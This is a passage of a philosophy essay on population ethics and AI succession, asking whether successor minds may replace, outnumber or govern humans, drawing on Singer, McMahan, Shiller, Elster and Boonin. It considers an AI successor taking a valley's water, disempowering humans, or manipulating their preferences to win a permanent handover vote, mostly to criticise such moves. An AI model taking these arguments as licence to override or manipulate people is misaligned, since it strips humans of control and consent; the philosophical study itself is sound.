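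Several philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all the principles that seem obviously right. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson, 2022) argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, not just for total utilitarianism. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) emphasizes that avoiding it means giving up some other principle. A few philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, conclude that we should accept it and distrust our revulsion, since nobody can intuitively grasp very large numbers. That may explain our revulsion at the original case, which involves billions of people, but it works less well for the case of ten humans under torture, where the numbers are small enough to picture.

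Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a recent attempt to avoid the repugnant conclusion. It starts from a different objection to the total view, which is that it implies the best future would be something like hedonium, endless copies of one efficient life. On the saturation view, new types of experience add a lot of value, while near-copies add less and less, with a ceiling on their total value. Lives barely worth living can't cover the full range of valuable experiences, so no number of them can match a varied world of excellent lives.

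The draft includes a toy version that converts an amount of welfare *x* into value *x* / (*x* + 1). Suppose human experiences form one type and successors' experiences another, and measure welfare in hundreds. In FADE, the humans contribute 7/8 and the successors 18/19, for a total of about 1.82. TAKEOVER gets 1.46 and KEEP 0.93. Multiplying the number of successors by 1,000 raises FADE only to 1.87 and TAKEOVER to 1.50, so FADE still ranks first. This is an exception to the rule that large enough numbers overcome any fixed weight, because each further successor adds less value than the one before.

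The protection is real but weaker than it looks. If we measured welfare in much larger units, the curve would be almost straight at these numbers and TAKEOVER would rank higher. More importantly, the saturation view protects types of experience, not particular people. A successor could preserve the human type by simulating some humans after getting rid of the originals. The billions of people who have already lived also count toward the human type, so the next ten may add very little. In the default version, near-identical suffering also counts for less as it accumulates, so if forty thousand people are all thirsty, each additional person's thirst matters less.

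*Eigenism* limits the value of numbers in another way, by valuing newcomers for what they add to the pattern of an existing community. If *M* barely happy strangers with no distinctive ties to a community of *N* people join it, their combined contribution is proportional to *M* / (*N* + *M*). With ten humans and twenty newcomers, that fraction is two-thirds. With 20,000 newcomers it is 0.9995, and it never reaches 1, so even a vast crowd of strangers can't swamp the community. But successors could apply the same formula with their own community as the existing one, which would make the humans the strangers.

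### When the successor chooses

So far this section has considered humans choosing between futures in which successors might or might not exist. Once a successor exists and governs the valley, the people living there are existing beings for it too. They exist whatever it decides, so presentism and necessitarianism require it to count them in full, as do actualism and total utilitarianism. No theory in this section lets it ignore living humans on the grounds that it arrived later or that they are human.

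Once successors exist, they have the same standing as the humans. Suppose there are ten humans and thirty successors. If the successors leave the water alone, the humans have 70 units each and the successors 80. If they take it, the humans have 10 and the successors 90. A presentist successor should leave it, because the total is then 3,100 rather than 2,800. But with more than sixty successors, their gain of 10 each would exceed the 600 units that the humans lose, and the presentist should take the water. Giving extra weight to existing beings no longer helps the humans, because the successors exist too and get the same weight.

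The valley example is more favorable to humans because the successor wants the river's water to run minds that don't exist yet. A presentist successor would ignore the happiness those minds might have and leave the river alone. A total utilitarian successor would count that happiness and, with several million minds at stake, probably take the water.

A presentist successor might be tempted to do this in two stages, as with Thornley's two levers. It could first create the minds using stored power, an act its theory treats as neither good nor bad in itself. When the power ran low, the minds would be existing beings who needed the river, and their several million claims would outweigh those of forty thousand humans. An honest presentist would foresee this. At the first stage only the humans and the existing successors count, so the foreseeable loss of the humans' water is a reason not to create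 the minds. The theory therefore protects the valley only if the successor looks ahead, and no longer does so once the minds exist.

Under presentism, humans stop counting once the last one dies. The same is true under necessitarianism if it covers only those who *will* exist whatever the successor chooses. Greaves's version is less clear-cut, because the outcomes she compares include the whole history of the universe, and the dead are part of every history still possible. They could still count if anything the successor did could make their lives go better or worse. Bostrom allows that a person-affecting view could in principle include past people, though he thinks the effects on them are likely to be small or zero. The total view still includes the dead in its sum, but unless their welfare can change after death, they add the same amount to every option and don't affect the choice.

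On the average view, the dead can affect which outcome is best even if their welfare is fixed. If we include 1,000 humans who died before the ten were born, with an average welfare of 40, FADE still has the highest average, at 41.26 against 41.15 for TAKEOVER. If the dead averaged only 20, TAKEOVER would have the highest, at 21.92 against 21.84 for FADE. The low welfare of people who died long ago would then count in favor of treating the living badly, which is a good reason to doubt the average view.

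The successor that finds the frozen cells and the letter is therefore choosing between two groups of merely possible beings, the children it could raise from the cells and the digital minds it could run with the same power. A presentist would have no reason to favor either group. A total utilitarian would favor the group with more total welfare, probably the digital minds. Neither would give any weight to the letter itself unless what happens now can still be good or bad for the people who signed it.

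## Whether beings may be replaced by better-off ones

If the successor runs digital minds instead of raising children from the frozen cells, nobody loses a life, but replacing someone who already exists with a better-off being means ending their life. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether this is permissible, mostly with reference to farm animals.

### The pig's bargain

The British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, quotes what came next: the pig dies early in return for its privileges, but gets a good bargain. Suppose a successor intelligence breeds humans, looks after them well, and painlessly kills each one at forty to make room for another. It could make the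 same argument to them, saying that it would never have created them on any other terms.

Henry Salt, an English advocate for animals, replied the same year in *The Philosopher and the Pig* by giving the pig a speech. The pig says that nobody asked whether it wanted to be born, and that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for being given life. Salt later added, in a passage Heikkinen quotes, that slave-breeders had defended themselves with the same argument, and that this argument would excuse parents for almost anything they did to their children.

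In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt argued that Stephen's comparison makes no sense. An existing life can be happy or unhappy, but nonexistence can't be either, so Salt concluded that nobody is better off for having come into the world. He recalled an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon-shooting, in which one member argued that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. Another member, W. E. Forster, replied that they had to consider a blue rock in existence, not one before existence.

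Salt's point about slavery is stronger than his point about nonexistence. Heikkinen notes that some lives seem bad enough to be worse than never existing. If that comparison makes sense, it's hard to see why a good life couldn't be better than never existing. But even if giving someone life benefits them greatly, it doesn't entitle the giver to take that life away.

According to an argument by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, which Heikkinen sets out, the pig is in the same position as the woman born in the valley after the takeover. If its life is good, it can't complain about the act that brought it into existence, but it can complain about how anyone treats it afterwards. Podgorski uses this to defend people who buy meat, since they affect only whether future animals exist, while farmers could breed the same animals and then let them live. Heikkinen rejects this defense. But even if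 it succeeds, the successor that kills people at forty is in the farmer's position, because it could let them live to eighty.

### Singer's changes of mind

Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, at first sided with Salt. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (Delon) describes how Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), under the influence of Parfit's work on the non-identity problem. Singer could find no good explanation of the procreation asymmetry, and without one it seems good to create happy beings. If it is good, it might make up for a death. Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*. The argument assumes that we can make up for killing one animal by creating another whose life is as pleasant as the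 rest of the first one's would have been.

Singer warns meat-eaters that if it is good to create happy life, we should apparently get rid of nearly all humans to make way for a far larger number of small, happy animals. He intends this to embarrass his opponents, but the same reasoning applied to digital minds is roughly the utilitarian case for succession. He also imagines clones bred as organ donors, with the minds of contented infants. Anyone who thinks happy pigs are replaceable, and who doesn't favor humans merely for their species, seems to have to accept this practice too.

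On the total view, ordinary adults are replaceable too, which Singer wanted to avoid. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, he tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings that are conscious but not self-aware, and the prior existence view to self-aware beings. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) notes that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition.

He still held that self-aware beings are special, but now because of their preferences. An animal that is conscious but not self-aware has experiences but no wishes about next year, so a painless death frustrates none of its plans. A farmer in the valley wants to bring in the harvest and see her daughter grow up. If she is killed, creating a happy mind somewhere else would fulfil neither wish. On this theory, humans are irreplaceable because of their preferences, so anyone who holds it must reject the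 irrelevance claim.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a preference utilitarian still wants to maximize something. If other people's preferences can outweigh the farmer's wish to live, he argued, then new preferences created to replace that wish should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered with what he calls the debit model, in which creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels the debit. For example, we have a reason to give water to a thirsty person, but no reason to make someone thirsty so that we can give them water.

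Suppose the farmer has 100 wishes for her future and will fulfill 90 of them if she lives. Her final balance is −10 if she lives and −100 if the successor kills her now. A new mind with a million wishes, all fulfilled, adds a million debits and cancels them all, for a total of zero. The successor therefore can't make up for the 90 wishes it frustrated, however many such minds it creates.

A problem with the debit model is that it counts nearly every birth as making things worse, because nearly everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled. If digital minds are possible, one could be designed to want only what it will get, and it would end life at zero, while a human child might end at −10. The model therefore has the strange implication that killing the people in the valley would be wrong, but that they should stop having children, and that there would be nothing wrong with contented machines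 taking the children's place.

Singer rejected the view that it would be better if none of us had been born. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, he imagined a universe of several billion people who lead rich lives but can't satisfy all their desires, and judged it better than a universe with no sentient life. To explain this, he held that some value depends on preferences, but that good lives also have value whatever anyone prefers. He admitted that it isn't easy to say what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

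McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that this leaves Singer with a dilemma. If frustrated preferences always take priority over the other kind of value, the joys in a new life can never justify its inevitable disappointments, and we should never have children. If they don't always take priority, the joys in enough new lives can outweigh one person's wish to go on living. McMahan also rejects the debit model, because if satisfying a desire only returned us to neutral, satisfying our preferences could never make our lives good.

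In a reply to commentators on the chapter, Singer conceded that credits can outweigh debits, and that his model doesn't rule out killing one being because another with a much better life will replace it. This is a large concession because advocates of succession promise such a life. Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, and Delon points out that he can therefore no longer rely on his earlier reasons for treating people as irreplaceable. On this view, people's rich lives and the grief they leave behind make them harder to replace than pigs, but a sufficiently happy successor could make up for both.

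### Who receives the compensation

Tatjana Višak argues in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013) that coming into existence neither benefits nor harms anyone, so the new animal's life doesn't compensate for the old one's death. When a farmer kills one pig and breeds another, the first pig loses the rest of its life, and the second is no better off than if it had never existed. On her view, utilitarians can therefore share Narveson's neutrality about making happy beings. The argument applies to every creature that can feel, so the people in the valley needn't prove that they have long-term plans to be protected by it.

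Heikkinen finds Višak's claim very difficult to defend, because some lives seem so bad that creating them must harm someone. McMahan similarly objects that the prior existence view can't explain what is wrong with creating a being whose whole life would be agony.

But part of Višak's objection holds even if existence can be a benefit, because the new mind's happiness goes to the new mind and not to the being it replaced. A court wouldn't order a railway responsible for a man's death to compensate his widow by paying a stranger, however much happier the money made the stranger. A utilitarian can still say that the world is better overall, but calling that compensation is misleading.

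McMahan adds that Parfit's cases support replaceability less than Singer thought. In those cases, a woman chooses which of two possible children to have, so the number of people is the same either way. Killing and replacing someone is different, because it creates a new person, while letting the existing person live doesn't. McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Both add sixty years of good life, but it's hard to believe we have equally strong reasons to do each.

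### Shiller's proposal

Derek Shiller wants humanity to make way for artificial minds without killing anyone. The argument of Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, runs as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without our defects, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfill.
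3. When we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that sustain humans would do more good if we used them to sustain artificial minds.
5. So once we can create such minds, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them our resources.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off when this would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Despite the non-identity problem, most of us think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own gain. Shiller argues that there is no clear line between refraining from harming future people and benefiting them.

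The two principles might be separated by the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which Shiller finds highly suspect. Whether we intend the harm cannot separate them, because neither principle mentions intentions. Our policies also affect who will exist, so we usually choose between better-off and worse-off groups, not between better and worse lives for the same people. This makes a duty not to choose the worse-off group hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the better-off one.

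He also argues that nearly every important policy will have some bad effects in the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything, so good effects must count as well. But this argument doesn't establish all he needs, because future benefits could offset future harms without requiring any sacrifice from us. Similarly, a surgeon may cut a patient because the cure outweighs the wound, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by has to give up a kidney.

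The argument about groups is more convincing, at least as advice to people who will create someone anyway. But Shiller also appeals to efficiency, saying that artificial minds would make our resources "go a lot farther". If that means more minds and not just better lives, the efficiency matters only if additional happy lives are worth creating, which people who accept the procreation asymmetry deny.

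Shiller says that his conclusion doesn't justify forcing replacement on living people, and that replacement doesn't involve anyone's suicide. Humanity would die out as people had artificial progeny instead of children, or as each generation had fewer children than the last. The change would have to be possible "in relative comfort", and the last humans would have the company of one another and of the artificial minds. He doesn't want to forbid anyone to have children, and he leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely the decent thing to do.

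In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose. Animals can't agree to have fewer young, so someone would have to impose eradication on them.

### Objections to his proposal

Shiller considers three objections. One is that imperfections give human life some of its depth, because overcoming obstacles is valuable. He agrees that they might, but thinks it extremely unlikely that we have by luck ended up with the best possible amount of misery. He points out that parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If some obstacles, such as a gambling problem, do improve a life, designers could give them to artificial minds.

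A second objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He may be right, but he applies different standards to the two technologies. He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds whatever traits they like, but doubts that doctors will ever be able to do something similar for people.

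Finally, humans, like pandas, might be worth keeping for the sake of diversity. Shiller replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than humans, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety. In any case, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough. The valley might be one of these communities, though its people would presumably want to know who decides that forty thousand humans are enough.

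Shiller ends by comparing attachment to our species with biases in favor of one's own sex or race. Yet his principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little, and people do seem to lose something when their deepest hopes for the future are disappointed. He can hold both views, because a wish can matter as evidence that its object is valuable and also because someone has it. A football fan may be biased in thinking that her club is the best in the country, but closing it would still be a loss to her. Similarly, if attachment to humanity is a bias, it is poor evidence that humanity is worth preserving, but the people who have it still stand to lose something.

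However, we don't count every such loss. If a man wants no foreigners on his street, most people wouldn't treat his disappointment as a reason to keep foreigners out. Shiller therefore needs to show that wanting human descendants is more like this man's wish than like the fan's, and his brief comparison with racial bias doesn't show that.

The phrase "comparatively low" is also ambiguous. If it means low compared with what future generations gain, then even the ten humans' total loss of 700 units of welfare in TAKEOVER is low once there are enough successors. Shiller mentions relative comfort, which suggests that he wants the loss to be low by our own standards too. But his principle doesn't explain why he rules out force, so he must be relying on something else, perhaps a right.

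### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) want artificial successors only as a fallback, in case something like runaway climate change or a pandemic kills everyone. Alexandre Erler discusses their proposal in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. These successors would take nothing from living people, and many people might like knowing that something would outlast them. Someone who objects to Shiller's proposal could therefore accept this one.

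Erler worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept the prospect of extinction too quickly, since the effort their policy requires might do more good if it went into preventing the disaster. He also worries that the policy would work poorly against a rogue superintelligence, which might interfere with it. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist the superintelligence. But Erler points out that if we had friendly AI systems powerful enough for that, we would expect them to save us as well. He concedes that it could be irresponsible to plan only for success.

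Erler also worries that the successors might have no experiences, which Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow. If survival requires only that someone's beliefs, memories and desires carry on in the right way, a person might even survive as an unconscious machine. Erler expects that few of us would want many extra years as sleepwalkers, even if we became extraordinary pianists. He concludes that the proposal makes more sense as an argument for developing conscious AI, since otherwise nobody would benefit.

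### Rights against being killed

If people have rights against being killed, killing the farmer wrongs her. Failing to create a digital mind wrongs nobody, because the mind never exists. The new mind's happiness might still be good, but it gives no one a claim that could compete with the farmer's. Replacement by killing therefore differs in kind from replacement by attrition, in which people gradually stop having children, even if the same minds end up running on the same river. The forum post *unpicking extinction* draws a similar contrast between anyone who would murder the writer, whom he can hardly regard as a worthy successor, and humanity gradually changing into something else, in which he sees nothing bad.

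McMahan reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the strength of your present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely your mind now is connected with your mind then. Adults' minds are strongly connected over time, so they have a strong interest in continuing to live. He also thinks we have a stronger reason to satisfy an existing being's interest in a good than to create someone new who would enjoy the same good. But the benefits to enough new people could still outweigh the farmer's interest, so he adds constraints against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it.

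McMahan thinks these constraints could give way in extreme conditions, and he is satisfied if such conditions never arise in practice. A successor with galaxies to fill might believe they have arisen, but if it can reach other galaxies, it has plenty of power without this river. Suppose we count only the minds the river would support, as Häggström recommended for the Milky Way, and take "several million" to mean four million. Then there are a hundred new lives for each person in the valley. Few people who believe in rights would let a doctor kill one patient so that a hundred more people could be conceived.

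A successor might instead argue that humans are to it as pigs are to us. McMahan holds that the strength of the constraints depends on a being's psychological capacities, so greater minds might have stronger protection. But that wouldn't weaken our protection, because our capacities would stay the same. The farmer would still have her plans for next year, and her mind would be just as connected with its own future, even if another being had plans for the next million years.

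Rights against killing protect people less well once they depend on the successor. If the successor diverts a river that people drink from, it kills them. If it has run the pumps and grown all the food for a century, it could let them die by stopping, and many philosophers think that letting people die is easier to justify than killing them. But the successor may have made them dependent, and then it can't justify stopping by claiming that it never owed them help, just as a guide who leads hikers into the mountains can't abandon them there on those grounds.

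### Losing control without losing lives

The rights-based answer works less well when nobody dies. *Eigenism* warns that utilitarians who believe AIs have moral standing might release rogue AIs to disempower humans, so that humans can't lock in their control of the long-term future. Suppose this works, and the successor runs the valley better than the town council did. The townspeople are healthy and have more water than before. The successor hasn't violated their right to life, and if harm means lower welfare, it may not have harmed them either.

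But they could still have a complaint, as the people of a prosperous colony do against a competent foreign governor. To explain that complaint, a defender of rights has to add a right to take part in governing oneself. This right would give the townspeople a say over their river, but it wouldn't entitle humans to decide everything that happens on Earth. If millions of digital minds with moral standing also live there, a purely human government would treat them as the governor treats the colony. A successor could respect the right by giving humans a share in decisions, without giving them the final say.

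Humanity can also lose control over generations, until nobody alive remembers having it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has mostly been "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals. Someone born under the successor has never had that control, so she hasn't lost it. Yet the colonists' grandchildren can make the same complaint as their grandparents, because the governor could still give them a vote. Attrition doesn't wrong people who are never born, but people born without a say can object to not having one.

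### Consent

People can give up many of their rights, so a successor could ask them to agree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worships an AI-based godhead, and suggests that an ideology in favor of letting AIs set humanity's goals may soon gain support. Suppose 39,000 of the valley's 40,000 people join such a movement and vote to let the successor govern forever, and the other 1,000 vote against.

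A majority can decide where to build a road, but it can't consent to someone else's death. Handing over the government is harder to classify because it is a collective decision, like the road, but a permanent one. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to win the next one, but there would be no next vote after this one. The decision would also bind people not yet born, most of whom might disagree. Requiring unanimity would go too far the other way, since one person could then overrule the other 39,999. It would be fairer to let the dissenters keep part of the valley and govern it themselves or, if the river can't be divided, to let the whole town reverse the decision later.

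Shiller's proposal doesn't need a vote, since each couple decides for itself. But for dissenters who want children, that choice may still mean less as fewer people share it. If only a thousand people keep having children, they may not be able to keep a school or hospital open. Nobody has violated their rights, just as young people don't violate anyone's rights by leaving a dying village. They have still lost something, and that loss should count as a harm under Shiller's principle.

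Since Shiller lets anyone who wants children have them, humanity would die out only if nearly everyone stopped wanting them. A successor, or the people building one, might try to bring that about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asks why we should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants if the arrangement itself produced those wants. He calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit what is available, through a process that the person neither chose nor noticed, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes this process from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning what one likes by experience.

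When Moravec predicts that people will get used to the robots, he is predicting that their preferences will adapt. Suppose the townspeople say after fifty years that they are glad not to govern. The successor could test this by making them a credible offer to give the government back. If most of them accept, they were probably content only because they had no alternative. If people who remember both arrangements decline, that is better evidence that the new one suits them.

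This check works less well against deliberate manipulation. The fox deceives itself, but a successor that understood people well enough could give them preferences that would never change back. We would then have to examine how it had gained their support. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of winning the vote whether the handover would be good or terrible for people. Winning would then be no evidence of which it would be, and the vote would be no more valid as permission than a signature given under hypnosis. If the successor had only a 20 percent chance of winning when the handover would be terrible, a yes vote would be nearly five times as likely for a good handover as for a terrible one, and so would be some evidence that the handover would be good.

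Outside influence alone can't invalidate consent, because parents, schools and advertisers shape everyone's preferences. A successor could also use Elster's argument against people who refuse, by saying that nobody has ever had the option of artificial descendants, so the wish for human ones may have adapted to the only kind available. That may be true of some people. The way to find out is to offer them the alternative honestly, but the successor might know the most about it, and it wants the river. If we ask people before the successor exists, it can't manipulate them, but they will know much less about what they are agreeing to, and many will be dead by the time it happens.

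## Whether the wishes of the dead bind those who come later

Everyone who signed the letter in the valley will be dead by the time the successor decides whether to bring up children from the frozen cells. Suppose it also promised them, while they were alive, never to flood the graveyard above the dam. A century after the last burial, nobody visits the graves, and raising the dam would flood them but power a hundred thousand more digital minds. The successor can keep or break its promise, and it can do what the letter asks or ignore it, but the dead won't know either way.

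### How an act could harm someone who has died

Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, because everything good and bad lies in sensation and the dead have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument from two main assumptions: only experiences are good or bad for us in themselves, and anything else can be bad for us only by causing bad experiences. Thomas Nagel pointed out that something can also be bad for us by keeping good experiences from us. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who is unconscious during a joyous occasion feels no pain but misses the joy. Killing the farmer would likewise be bad for her because she would miss the rest of her life.

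This reply doesn't show that flooding the graveyard would harm the people buried there, because the flood would take no years or pleasure from them. Someone can therefore believe both that killing the townspeople would have been a terrible harm and that nothing the successor does after their deaths can be bad for them.

To go further, we need a kind of harm that never reaches its victim's experience. Many people already believe in one. In an example from David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019), Carol has agreed to be faithful to Bob but secretly cheats on him. He never finds out, and his experiences are exactly what they would have been otherwise. Boonin expects most readers to agree that she has harmed him. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, a review of the book, sets out the argument that Boonin builds on such cases, which runs roughly as follows:

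1. Carol can harm Bob without his ever feeling it.
2. If she can, that is because frustrating a person's desire harms that person.
3. People have desires about what happens after they die, and later acts can frustrate those desires.
4. So a later act can harm someone who is already dead.

The second step is controversial, but the conclusion may hold without it. Chan (2023) notes in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* that an objective list theorist could say Bob's life goes worse because honest relationships are good for people, and could then reach the same conclusion about the dead. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong even if it harms no one can object to flooding the graveyard without believing in posthumous harm.

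But Bob is alive when Carol cheats on him, and the dead are not around to suffer a loss. George Pitcher answered this difficulty in 1984, and Joel Feinberg defended a similar view. As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher holds that the victim is the "ante-mortem person", who was once alive, rather than the dead "post-mortem person". On this view, flooding the graveyard harms the farmer who, at sixty, wanted to lie undisturbed beside her husband, because it thwarts that wish.

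Pitcher's best-known example is meant to show that the flood does not reach back in time and do something to her. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he imagined that the world would be blown to pieces during the next presidency. Reagan would then already have been the next-to-last president of the United States while he was in office, although nobody knew it. The explosion would only make this description of him true, without sending anything back to the 1980s.

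Boonin similarly distinguishes causing something to happen from making it the case that something is true. If you believe in June that it will snow at Christmas, the weather in December settles whether your belief was true, without affecting your brain in June. He adds that if Bob is on the other side of the world, Carol harms him the instant she cheats, and no physical cause could travel that fast. So if frustrating a desire can harm someone, it doesn't do so by physical causation. Timmerman thinks this comparison succeeds, but suspects that it counts against the desire theory as much as it supports posthumous harm.

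### Whether it really is a harm

Ernest Partridge objected that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". Pitcher could agree that nothing the farmer did or felt will change. They disagree about whether her welfare can depend on anything else. The philosopher David Velleman thinks of a person's current well-being as a fact about the present, not as a relation between the person and her future. We do seem to think this way normally. If the farmer was healthy and content at sixty, it's odd to say that she was worse off that year because of a dam the successor built a century after her death.

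Pitcher is committed to saying so, since he thinks the person is harmed at the times when she has the desire. A defender of posthumous harm could drop this claim and say only that the person's life as a whole went less well in one respect, without dating the harm. That view is less odd, but it makes the harm sound smaller, and the harm probably is smaller than most harms to the living.

Partridge denied that the dead can be harmed but allowed that they can be wronged. Others, such as James Stacey Taylor, deny both. The successor would have a reason to leave the dam alone whether the flood harmed the farmer or just wronged her. Only Taylor's position would remove this reason.

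*Ante-Mortem and Post-Mortem Conundrums*, a thesis in defense of Pitcher and Feinberg, counts Joan Callahan's criticism among the most influential. Callahan argued in 1987 that when we feel we could harm the dead, we are picturing them as they were when alive, and that our sense of obligation has other explanations. We carry out a will because the heirs have a claim to the money, or because the cause it supports is a good one. This explains many of our judgments about wills. If a miser left instructions to burn his fortune, for example, few people would think his executor had much reason to follow them.

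Callahan's view explains less about the painter Clyfford Still, Boonin's opening example. Still worked for most of his life to keep his paintings together in a single museum or, failing that, to have them locked away for good. The museum opened about thirty years after his death. In the meantime, roughly 2,400 works could have gone to collectors and galleries around the world, where people would have enjoyed them. If his wish mattered during those years, it can't have been simply because it served the living. Callahan could answer that a complete collection has artistic value, so the case doesn't refute her, but I doubt that everyone who sympathizes with Still has that value in mind.

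Timmerman concludes that Boonin's argument will persuade mainly people who already accept a desire theory of welfare or share his judgments about cases like Carol's. That seems right, so the argument might not persuade a successor. One that counted only pleasure and pain would reject the first premise as false.

### Wishes people have given up

If a wish can matter after its holder has died, it might also matter after its holder has stopped wishing it. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son decided to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. If the son hates roller coasters by then, hardly anyone would think that he should go anyway, or that the boy's wish is even a small reason to go. Perhaps wishes lose their force once nobody has them, in which case all of ours would lose their force when we die.

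R. M. Hare distinguished now-for-now preferences, such as wanting a drink now, from now-for-later preferences, such as wanting now to go for a ride at fifty. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen uses these terms to ask how much weight an old preference about the present should get. In his example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling, but she recently changed her mind and is now mildly in favor. If only the strength of preferences counts, Tom should follow her earlier preference and keep the house.

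Parfit has a good explanation of why the roller-coaster wish lapses. Many desires for the future implicitly depend on our still having them when the time comes. The boy wants a ride because he assumes he will enjoy it. Once he no longer wants it, that condition is not met, so missing the ride does not frustrate his old desire.

Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her fears about whether she will achieve them. He comes to strongly want her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. He wants her to succeed even if he later stops caring. The wishes in the letter are like this, because people who ask for something to happen after their deaths don't make the request conditional on still wanting it then.

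So Brandt's example doesn't show that death cancels wishes. Dying also differs from changing one's mind, because a person who changes her mind withdraws her old wish, as she is entitled to do. Brandt's son did this at fifty, but nobody has withdrawn the farmer's wish.

Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, tests this idea of withdrawal with a sailor named Simbad, who wants a burial at sea all his life but asks in his last week to be buried in the churchyard beside his wife. Bostrom is exploring a theory that gives a desire more weight the longer someone has held it, which seems to favor the sea. He suggests several ways to avoid this result. The late wish may have been better informed, or Simbad may always have wanted a fitting end and only recently realized what that was. We may also think of ourselves as the executor of his last wishes, and not as a benevolent despot trying to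 satisfy as many of his desires as possible. If none of this applied, Bostrom would accept that the theory recommends the sea. That is a reason to prefer the executor's approach, which correctly favors the churchyard without extra assumptions about Simbad's wishes. An executor follows a person's last competent instructions, which remain in force after death.

A patient who can no longer make decisions is a case between someone who has changed her mind and someone who has died. Doctors and relatives often ask what she would have chosen, given her past values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports that this standard, called substituted judgment, is preferred for formerly competent patients, especially in law. The patient's old values still count, although she may no longer be able to hold them. They can conflict with her present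 comfort, for instance if she once refused a treatment that would now ease her pain. The dead have no present comfort, so their old wishes have one less concern to compete with.

Substituted judgment also allows for the possibility that the townspeople misunderstood what they were asking for. If the cells had deteriorated so that any children would be in constant pain, the successor could safely assume that the signers would have withdrawn the letter. A commenter on the forum post *What we owe the past* similarly asks whether past conservationists would still endorse their priorities if they knew what we know. But a successor allowed to correct the values of the dead as well as their factual beliefs could soon conclude that, on reflection, they would have agreed with it about everything. It would be safer to correct only the factual mistakes.

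### Burial, promises and the future of the species

The farmer's wish to lie beside her husband is about her own life, or at least about what becomes of her, as are wishes for a good name and for people to keep their promises to her. The wish that there should always be humans is world-regarding, and many philosophers think that fulfilling such wishes doesn't affect the welfare of the person who holds them. On their view, if the stranger on the train succeeds, that is good for the stranger but not for Parfit, who wanted her to succeed.

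World-regarding wishes can therefore survive forgetting and death, because they don't depend on the holder's continuing to care. But the same example also suggests that fulfilling them does the holder no good.

Boonin counts only desires about things relevant to the person's own life, a restriction much like that of Parfit's Success Theory. On this principle, flooding the graveyard could harm the farmer, and leaving the cells in the vault could harm the few technicians who spent their last years preparing them. Leaving them there would not harm a shopkeeper who signed the letter because he liked the idea, or a Roman soldier who once hoped the human race would last forever.

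If that is right, the shopkeeper's wish could still matter without affecting his welfare. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses a preference for the survival of the rhino. The death of the last rhino would frustrate this preference even if the person who had it never found out. An unrestricted preference theory counts this as bad, whether or not it is bad for that person. The shopkeeper's wish might also be evidence that humanity is worth continuing, if he had good reasons for it. Living people also have an interest in whether anyone will take them into account after they die. A commenter on *What we owe the past* writes that it makes her happy now to know that her partner would carry on some of her projects if she died, and that he could hardly make her believe this if it weren't true.

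That last reason is weaker for a successor. Once every human is dead, nobody is left for it to reassure.

### Fourteen dead for every living person

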